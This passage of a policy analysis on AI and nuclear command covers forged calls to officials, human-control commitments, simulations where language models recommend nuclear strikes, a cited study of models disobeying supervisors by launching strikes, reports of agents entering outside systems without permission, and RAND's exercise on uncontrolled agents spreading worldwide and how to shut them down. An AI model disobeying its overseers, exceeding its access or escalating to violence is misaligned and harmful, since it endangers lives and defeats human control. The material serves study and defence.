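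A ban on such apps would probably not last, because they are quick and work between governments that share no secure system. Feaver's point about work-arounds also applies, since a minister who finds the secure telephone too slow will use an ordinary one.

Attackers can also use weak informal channels to get around the strong protection of formal ones. A president who believed a forged call from an ally might issue a real order with the right codes, which would pass every later check. Shanahan's warning about fabricated statements by leaders in a nuclear crisis concerns this kind of deception. Corrupted sensor data could mislead a president in the same way, but forging a call requires no access to a military network.

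### What a detector's warning is worth

Software that flags suspected forgeries looks like the obvious defence. Imagine that a government's offices receive 10,000 urgent calls, of which 1%, or 100, are forged. A detector flags 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls:

- forged calls flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- genuine calls flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- share of flagged calls that are forged: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

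About 85% of the warnings are therefore false alarms, even though the detector catches nearly all the forgeries. An officer who refused every flagged call would turn away more than five genuine callers for each impostor. The detector is more useful for reassurance, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged calls, about one in 940, are forged.

The result depends heavily on how common forgeries are. If an enemy places enough fake calls during a crisis that 20% of urgent calls are forged, the same detector's warnings are right about 82% of the time. Nobody in the office would know that the share had changed, and staff who had spent months dismissing false alarms might well dismiss the correct warnings too.

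The 90% and 5% figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish. A detector's score depends on which forgeries its makers test it with, and the detector may do worse on voices from a new cloning tool or over a poor phone line. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) reports that India is funding projects to detect forged audio and video, including one to spot cloned voices in real time. The published accounts of the calls to officials described here credit people, not software, with noticing the deception.

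Those people did not do especially well either, even though Matulionis knew the real Umerov and Dokos could see a face on the screen. The targets who became suspicious during a call or exchange mostly noticed something odd in what the impostor said, which suggests that staff should watch for strange requests more than strange voices. But the sample is small, and it is biased because hoaxers publish their successes, while an official who hangs up on an impostor may never mention it.

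### Call-backs, shared codes and signed messages

Seth recommends ending the conversation and calling the person back on a number already saved in the phone, not one the caller supplies. The Greek and Lithuanian governments both did roughly this, but only after their advisers had talked to the impostor. A call to Umerov's office beforehand would probably have prevented both hoaxes, whether the hoaxers used AI or make-up. Greek officials have since indicated that they are tightening their communication rules, according to Euro2day's *Dokos, the blunders with the pranksters and Maximos*.

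To compare call-backs with the detector, suppose that call-backs fail to expose 2% of forgeries because the attacker controls the real person's phone, and that 10% of genuine callers do not pick up. For the same 10,000 calls:

| Rule | Forgeries accepted | Genuine calls delayed for a check | Genuine calls refused or left unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged call | 10 | 0 | 495 |
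| Call back flagged callers only | about 12 | 495 | about 50 |
| Call back everyone | 2 | 9,900 | 990 |

Calling everyone back stops the most forgeries but leaves 990 genuine calls unconfirmed. Calling back only flagged callers is far less work, but it lets through every forgery the detector misses. It also accepts slightly more forgeries than refusing flagged calls outright, because a few impostors pass the call-back.

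An attacker can also interfere with the call-back. Before the strike on Ali Khamenei, Israel made his bodyguards' phones seem busy, and an enemy could do the same to a minister's phone while sending orders in the minister's name. Spyware on the phone would be worse. Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2025 that the FBI was giving Senate staff only basic phone security advice, and urged it to recommend stronger protections already built into their phones, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode.

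A shared code is quicker. Two officials agree on a word or a question in person, and either can ask for it during a call. It costs almost nothing and works against an impostor using make-up as well as one using AI. But people forget codes, an eavesdropper can reuse one, and a new minister may not have any. Officials also have to agree on codes before a crisis, which is awkward between governments that barely trust each other.

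Digital signatures work best for written messages. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and the recipient's device checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. Imitating a face or voice doesn't help a forger, and genuine messages should almost never fail the check. But a signature shows only that someone used the right key. That person could be a thief with an unlocked phone or a captured leader forced to sign.

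Walker suggested in 2022 that leaders' offices exchange encryption keys, screen callers better and consider voice recognition software. Voice recognition now looks like the weakest of these ideas, because voice cloning copies the vocal features that the software measures.

### How much checking a crisis allows

A five-minute call-back would use up most of the seven minutes an American president might have to respond to a missile warning. American nuclear conferences already run on secure lines, so the problem is worse for allied leaders, governors and police chiefs who try to reach the leadership from outside those lines. Shanahan notes that leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear crises. A call-back would then take up little of the available time.

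Sceptics can fairly ask whether this checking is worth the delay, since few known forgeries have changed a government's decision. The Zelensky video did not produce a surrender, the Rubio impersonation failed, and the Umerov impersonation drew out some indiscreet remarks and a good deal of publicity. If forgeries are rare and mostly harmless, a rule that delays 99 genuine calls for each forged one could easily do more damage than the forgeries.

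The public record probably understates the danger, because a state that changed a rival's decision with a forged call would have every reason to hide it. The Singapore frauds also show that a well-prepared impostor can get people to act. But the sceptics are right that governments should not check every order equally. How strictly they check should depend on how much harm obeying a false order would do compared with delaying a real one. An officer told to evacuate a headquarters can start moving people while checking the order. An officer told to open fire, or to hand over command to someone new, should normally wait for proof. A ceasefire order is harder to judge, because obeying a forged one leaves troops exposed to attack, while ignoring a real one may restart the war.

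## AI advice to leaders and the rule that a human decides

AI can mislead a leader from outside the government, through a forged call, or from inside it, through the warnings, summaries and lists of options that the leader's own staff prepare. Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI in nuclear command with a rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The rule guards against a machine launching weapons on its own, but it does much less to prevent a human from making that decision based on incorrect information from a machine.

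### What governments have promised

Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve what it does. In nuclear command, being "in the loop" has traditionally meant more than giving the final order. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes people who also checked and analysed reports from warning systems and dealt with technical faults.

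The same group's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the commitments of seven nuclear-armed states. It lists none for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main commitment | What humans will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report before the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
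| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Britain | The same joint paper, and an AI strategy of June 2022 | As for France, plus "human political control" of the weapons at all times |
| China | Statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; humans also take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons generally |
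| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT review | Human judgement plays "a decisive role", under the top leadership's oversight |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Statement to the United Nations | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The most important difference is that the American, British and French versions include the word "informing". Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision itself, so a president could comply by approving a recommendation that no person had checked. A promise to keep humans in control of informing the decision should also cover warning and advice. But its practical meaning is unclear, since American computers already merge early-warning data before a person sees it.

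The 2022 joint paper has become a standard reference on AI although, as Shanahan points out, it never mentions AI. The State Department put almost the same sentence in its draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

None of these commitments is a treaty, so a later president or general secretary could drop the Biden–Xi statement without breaking any law. The fact sheet finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. The Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026, but that policy commits only the United States.

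In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's nuclear decisions. Although this is law, it is a statement of policy with no penalty in the quoted text, and a later Congress could repeal it. Its wording on human action covers only carrying out a decision, so a president who based the decision on a faulty AI briefing would not violate it.

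Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept a rule written by others. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either voted against it or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members.

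The treaty banning nuclear weapons binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026 its 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, but all nine of those states boycotted the conference (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). Talks on autonomous weapons in general ended in November with a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to limit the weapons (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

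SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm arms control institute, notes that academics still disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, and that the United States prefers the term "human judgement" when discussing conventional force. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. The seven governments probably found the rule easy to endorse partly because each can decide what it means.

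### How AI can shape a human's decision

Shanahan supports the rule but thinks it distracts from a harder problem, which is finding every place where AI has influenced what a leader believes. Many of those places are outside nuclear command, so finding them is much harder than writing a ban on automated launch.

In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition program wrongly labels some lorries at a Russian base as missile launchers. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the night's reports, and the summary describes launchers leaving the base. A planning tool processes the summary and moves "raise nuclear alert" to the top of its list of options. The intelligence chief then warns the president about the launchers, and the head of Strategic Command separately recommends an alert. The president thinks the two reached the same view independently, but both are relying on one mislabelled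 photograph.

People were involved at several points in that chain, and the president still made the decision. The analyst might have caught the mistake by looking at the photograph, but the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

Errors also add up. Suppose four programs work in sequence, each makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, and nobody catches any of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

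1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

The figures are invented, and a later program might sometimes correct an earlier one's mistake. But testing each program alone would show 98% reliability, and only a test of the whole chain would reveal the higher error rate. Shanahan thinks no existing model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are essential but insufficient.

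American plans make such chains more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy, published in 2022, to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. Two of its main aims are to use AI to organise and analyse incoming information faster and to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the same effort. This is evidence that the Pentagon intended to build the connection, but not that AI output now reaches nuclear commanders through it.

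Shanahan's argument is about what could happen. There is no public case of an unnoticed AI error changing a nuclear decision. The closest real parallel is the American strike on the school in Minab, where humans approved an AI-generated target list that contained an error, even though they had more time than a missile warning would allow.

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". That seems right, but it doesn't make the principle less valuable. A machine with no launch authority can at worst persuade someone to give the order, and that person has a chance to refuse.

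### Language models in invented crises

Several research groups have had language models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent was not told that it was an accident.

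At least one side threatened nuclear force in all 21 games the models played, and both sides did in 95%. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on a limited military target, in 95% of games. That figure may be too high, because it appears to count every action above a certain level, including the threat of a strategic strike. In one game Claude described making that threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower but still extreme level that accidents then escalated to all-out war.

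No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The rules probably encouraged this, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory.

Deadlines had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly by staying restrained while its opponents advanced. In scenarios with a deadline it won six of eight, and in each of them it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. A model can therefore look safe in one test and dangerous in another that differs mainly in when the game ends. These deadlines limited the number of turns, so the results don't show how a model behaves with seven minutes left on a clock.

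*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more questions and a simpler format. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, such as a statement that the state's survival was at risk. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

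The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which they recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

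The inconsistent answers are more worrying for anyone who wants advice. All five answers matched on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice also depended on the client: the average nuclear rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines, and models advising China often cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

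A third study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival without risking retaliation and whose leaders expected to win. When victory was certain without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40% of runs in English but in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, the figure rose to 93%. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37%. The language a model reasons in can therefore change its recommendation, which few staff officers would expect.

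GPT-5.2 appears in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader | No deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Payne | Leader | Deadline | Reached that level in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Realistic scenarios with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
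| Touchent | Adviser | Certain victory, no possible retaliation | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |

These results measure somewhat different things, but they differ too much for any one of them to show how the model generally responds to questions about nuclear weapons. A government considering a model would have to test it with the instructions, documents and software the government would use.

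The newest models in these experiments include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There appear to be no published results of this kind for the leading companies' later models. Those models may be more consistent, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

### A model as leader and a leader with a model

A model that plays a president makes decisions that nobody proposes to let it make. A real president can reject a model's advice, ask for the evidence or listen to someone else. A recommendation to strike might make a president more cautious if it revealed how badly the model had misread the situation. Conversely, a model that gives moderate advice in every test could encourage a strike by exaggerating the threat in its summary, and none of the three studies above would detect that.

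The format also weakens the comparison, because staff would normally ask an AI tool what had happened or what a rival might do next, and would rarely ask it to pick one letter from a list. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also didn't test people on their scenarios, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent or less willing to make threats.

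A better experiment would give several groups of officials the same crisis, provide AI advice to only some groups, and sometimes make that advice wrong. Differences between the groups' decisions would show the effect of the advice. The existing studies can still help researchers choose what to test. For example, if repeated runs give different answers, an official who wants a particular policy could keep asking until the model recommends it, then show the president only that answer.

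### When people follow wrong advice

Studies of automation bias are more relevant because people make the decisions in them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. Most then received a suggestion from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

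In the easier rounds, where a guide showed the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

This is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. The cadets also knew the task better, scoring 77% in practice rounds while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the experiment cannot show that training caused it. Cadets did respond sensibly to information about reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested.

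The reported rate of the opposite error, rejecting good advice, is much higher, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But judging by the number of trials, these figures seem to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, they are weak evidence of distrust of AI.

Distrust of machines can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. A commander trained only to doubt machines might make the same mistake.

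Judging a silhouette, as the cadets did, is very different from making a president's decisions in a missile crisis. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and they could check that suggestion by looking at the image. A president would usually hear the assessment before forming a view and could not personally check the satellite data. The study also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. These errors matter a great deal for early warning.

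Better AI could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. If a warning program is right every day for ten years, its operators get no practice in overruling it, and the officer on duty when it fails may never have seen it make a serious mistake.

### The case for AI advice

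Shanahan and other critics accept that AI could make nuclear decisions safer. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among AI's benefits, but also identifies new weaknesses that could lead to inadvertent escalation. A program that distinguished launches from harmless events more accurately would spare leaders some false alarms. It might also detect the early signs of a real attack before a tired officer did. Shanahan says AI could also help monitor arms control agreements and secure warheads.

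AI can greatly reduce staff work. Before 2026, a US Army corps using the Maven targeting system needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Targeting is easier to speed up than a decision about war, but a similar reduction in the work of collecting reports would give advisers more time to discuss them.

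The leader gains that time only if the military does not come to expect faster answers. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", though humans would keep authority.

More options could help too, especially if the prepared war plans offer only large strikes, but there is little evidence that models would supply them. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed choices on a sample of prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly by combining existing options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Such advice can be useful, but a competent staff already provides it, and a president with seven minutes cannot read many more options.

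AI may be most useful for checking human work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) favours using AI to support human oversight, planning and predictive maintenance, while keeping human judgement in critical decisions. A program could, for instance, compare a briefing with the underlying reports and list any evidence the briefing leaves out. If the program failed, the staff would still have the original briefing, so this seems much safer than letting the program write it.

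### Automated retaliation

A few strategists argue instead that taking humans partly out of the loop could prevent war. A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. An attacker might hope that the surviving leaders would lose their nerve, and a machine that was certain to retaliate would remove that hope.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of this idea in 2025 with survey experiments. According to Payne, they found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. The result matters because deterrence depends on what the other side believes. However, the experiments tested people's reactions to a described threat, so they cannot show how often such a system would fire by mistake.

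Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.2% a year and automation halves it to 0.1%. If the automated system also has a 0.2% annual chance of firing because of a fault, the total risk rises to about 0.3%. Even if the system deterred every attack, it would reduce the total risk only if its chance of firing by mistake were below 0.2% a year. Nobody can measure such a low rate in advance, because no test can reproduce decades of operation and every possible crisis.

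A rival also has to know that the system exists, as the secrecy around Perimeter showed, and believe that it is automatic. If a government announced a fully automatic system, its enemies would reasonably suspect a hidden off switch. Convincing them might require revealing details that would help them attack the system. Shanahan also warns that even appearing to reduce human oversight could be destabilising, because a rival that fears a faulty machine has a reason to disable it early.

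Language models would be a particularly poor choice for the job. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes in simulations. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. A simple mechanical trigger would at least be easier to understand, but it could not detect that the attack was over or that the leadership had ordered a ceasefire.

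### What meaningful control would require

A human decision provides real protection only if the person making it knows where AI has been used. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A general label would soon become useless, because almost every document might carry one. Attaching the disclosure to particular claims would help more. The president would then hear, for example, that an image program counted the launchers and that no analyst has yet looked at the pictures.

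The leader also needs evidence that does not come through the same program. Staff should trace reports to their sources and count two assessments of one photograph as one piece of evidence. They could also run a model several times and report any disagreement, which would have exposed the unstable answers in the nuclear benchmark. Agreement would prove less, since a model may repeat the same error in every run. A telephone call to a radar crew, as in the 1979 false alarm, is better evidence than running the model again.

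Seven minutes leaves little time for such questioning, so most of it has to happen before a crisis, when officials can find out which tools feed into nuclear advice and how those tools fail. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to begin studying this now, with help from companies and universities. During a crisis, a president who does not intend to launch on warning has much more time to ask what an assessment is based on.

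Finally, someone advising the leader has to be able to disagree. Advisers could easily write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, as the cadets did. It is not known how much this contributed to the cadets' good results, but it would at least record what advisers thought before the AI influenced them. At least one adviser should also have access to the raw evidence and the right to speak directly to the leader. That adviser will sometimes delay a correct warning, but if superiors punish every such delay, soon nobody will be willing to object.

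Governments could test these arrangements by inserting a false AI summary into an exercise and seeing whether anyone stops it before it reaches the person playing the president. In other exercises the AI should be right and the people wrong, so that officers do not learn to ignore it.

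## RAND's exercise on an attack by autonomous AI agents

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 50 people to play the officials who advise the US president while uncontrolled AI agents spread through computers worldwide. The scenario is fictional, and its results are only what the players said and recommended. AI companies have since disclosed that agents entered outside systems, including an Australian government portal, without permission, so parts of the scenario can now be compared with real events.

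### Four runs of one crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each took two hours, and players did not have to prepare. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials of the National Security Council, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. They discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had drawn up, then settled on a recommendation to the president.

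In the first turn, a huge cyber attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants, and nobody knows who is responsible. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government now has confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

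| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Everyone in the fourth run came from government, while three-quarters of the participants in the third were junior analysts. Where the two groups reached the same view, their agreement is some reason to think the view did not depend on who took part.

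No one played the president or had to carry out an order. The exercise therefore tested the advice participants gave, and it provides little evidence about whether a decision would have reached the people who had to act on it.

### Why everything depended on attribution

Almost everything the players recommended depended on attribution, or establishing who or what carried out the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

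The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan to deter China while asking Chinese engineers to cooperate closely. Waiting for proof was also unattractive, because if an agent doubled the number of machines it ran on every day, it would go from 1,000 machines to 128,000 in the week between the two turns.

A simple calculation shows how sure a president might need to be. Suppose that confronting China over something rogue agents did would be three times as harmful as cooperating with China after a Chinese attack. If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, confrontation is the better choice only if:

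3 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 75%.

A president who was only 60% sure that China was responsible would then do better to cooperate. The weights are invented, and an adviser who expected an invasion of Taiwan within hours might reverse them, which would lower the threshold to 25%. Two advisers could therefore agree about the evidence and still recommend opposite responses. Better attribution would help, but it would settle their disagreement only if it came close to certainty.

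In every run, the players wanted to know what further attacks might come, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions. In the war game on nuclear command, by contrast, vulnerability made many players more cautious, perhaps because they were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Many of the steps open to RAND's players were far less drastic.

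AI also complicates attribution. Investigators might identify the model behind an attack and the company that built it, but still not know who was running the model or whether that person intended the attack. A criminal in one country can run a downloaded Chinese model on rented servers in another. The players asked for ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

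A government could also lie about having lost control of an AI agent. That excuse would be as convenient as Iran's claim that isolated units had struck Oman, and much harder to disprove. RAND's players did not have to deal with this because the scenario gave them the answer in the second turn, but a real president might never get one.

### What a president could do without knowing

Players also identified responses that they thought would be sound whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options:

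- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command, control and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

The term "no-regret" is slightly too strong. Planning has almost no downside, but isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital, a bank or a government department that relies on it. The players said they could not estimate the wider effects of emergency measures. Strengthening defences is also slow, so most of that work would have to happen before the crisis. Even so, identifying these actions may be the exercise's most useful result for executive command, because a president could take some of them in the first hours without relying on a guess about China.

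### Missing capabilities

The players produced a long list of things they wished the government already had.

| What players wanted | Runs in which it came up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of selected machines | All four | Companies own the machines, and infected ones may ignore the signal |
| Faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks | All four | Most AI specialists work in private companies |
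| A way to counter-attack the agents | All four | Nobody was sure how |
| Backups for systems such as finance, food and health care | All four | The existing systems might be beyond recovery |
| International cooperation, including with China | All four | Governments would have only days to arrange it |
| Plans for informing the public | Two | Players disagreed about what civilians should do |
| Communications they could trust | One | Agents may already be inside ordinary networks |

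Players raised selective shutdown every time because switching off everything would do enormous damage. But they did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Foreign companies make many of the robots in use, so the government would also need their help. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, since a compromised machine might not carry out a command sent over the network.

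A remote shutdown switch has the same "always and never" problem as a nuclear weapon: it must always work when authorized and never work otherwise. An attacker who forged the signal could cause a common-mode failure, stopping every vehicle or water pump that had the switch. Giving each region and industry its own codes would limit the damage from a stolen code, but would mean contacting more people in an emergency. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights and did not settle how the switches should work.

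Rapid analysis of AI models would mean capturing a copy of the agent and studying what it could do, how to stop it and perhaps how to communicate with it. Players were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for AI companies to help. Companies have more of the experts, but one of them might have built the agent, and that company's lawyers would want to control what the company told the government.

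In discussions of public messaging, some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. A government that had lost its usual means of reaching people would have trouble telling them to stop.

Trusted communications is the most surprising entry. Players in every run recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but someone pointed out in only one run that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for it. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that "many participants" wanted secure communications, so concern may have been wider than the detailed account suggests. Still, the problem is easy to overlook when all the players are in the same room.

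### A prepared channel to Beijing

Players in all four runs thought that responding to a global outbreak would require China's cooperation, and they wanted a back channel that both governments had already used to discuss the risk. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement would not serve this purpose, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not runaway agents in commercial data centres.

Starting such a conversation during an attack would be very difficult. If Washington told Beijing that software nobody controlled was damaging Chinese factories, possibly from American servers, Beijing might reasonably suspect a cover story. The claim would be easier to check if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as a sample of the agent's code or records of where it had spread. Both would still hesitate to share that evidence, because it could reveal which of their own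 networks were weak and how well their spies could see into the other side's networks.

The channel would also need its own protected link and a reliable way to identify the people using it. Otherwise an AI agent or a third country could forge messages between the two capitals. Technical staff would need to reach one another too, since two presidents cannot settle on a call which servers to disconnect.

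Players also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and asked for ways to deter that. This suggests that some forms of confrontation with China are compatible with cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline for much of the Cold War while aiming missiles at each other. The conflict is between cooperation and sudden mobilisation, and a government that already had adequate forces in place would have less need to mobilise.

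### How much four runs can establish

RAND uses such games to identify which questions matter in a poorly understood problem, and this exercise does that reasonably well. The finding on attribution is credible even with 50 players, because the argument that one response interferes with another is easy to follow.

The exercise is much weaker evidence of what a real committee would do. The researchers invited people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or were recommended by RAND's own AI experts. Officials who think the subject far-fetched were probably less likely to attend. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and RAND analysts later decided from their notes which issues were most important.

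RAND gave all four groups essentially the same crisis, so the exercise, unlike the war game on nuclear command, had no comparison group. Its results cannot show that faster attribution would have led to better decisions, or that any item on the wish list would be worth its cost. Players who spend two hours looking for missing capabilities will nearly always find some. RAND plans further runs in which players may have rapid attribution, better-protected infrastructure or a prepared plan. Comparing those with the original runs would be more informative.

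The scenario also assumes, most importantly, that agents can spread through the world's systems faster than governments can remove them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. AI may change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. That makes serious AI-enabled attacks more plausible, but the argument concerns what states could do with AI and doesn't show that agents would start such a campaign themselves.

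### Last-resort measures and the government's own links

In the second turn, players discussed fighting the agents with measures ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of the most drastic ideas: high-altitude nuclear explosions that would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI programs that would crowd out or remove the rogue one. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, considers them only for an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity.

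The nuclear option looks worst. Shielding varies so much between buildings and devices that nobody can know how much damage the electromagnetic pulse would do without detonating a weapon. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 weapons. Unless other nuclear powers received a convincing explanation in advance, the detonations would look to them exactly like a first strike.

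It would also damage American command. Many power companies, telephone exchanges and police forces probably have much less shielding than the E-4B command aircraft. A president might therefore still reach missile crews but not the people who had to restore electricity and clear infected machines. The order would also be strange, because it would require crews trained to refuse illegal orders to fire weapons over countries that had not attacked. In Russia, the effects could resemble the conditions that Perimeter was built to detect.

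Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but many companies and governments would have to act together, and a capable agent might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, on which emergency services, finance, industrial control and some military functions depend. Official networks that appear separate may also use the same commercial cables and buildings.

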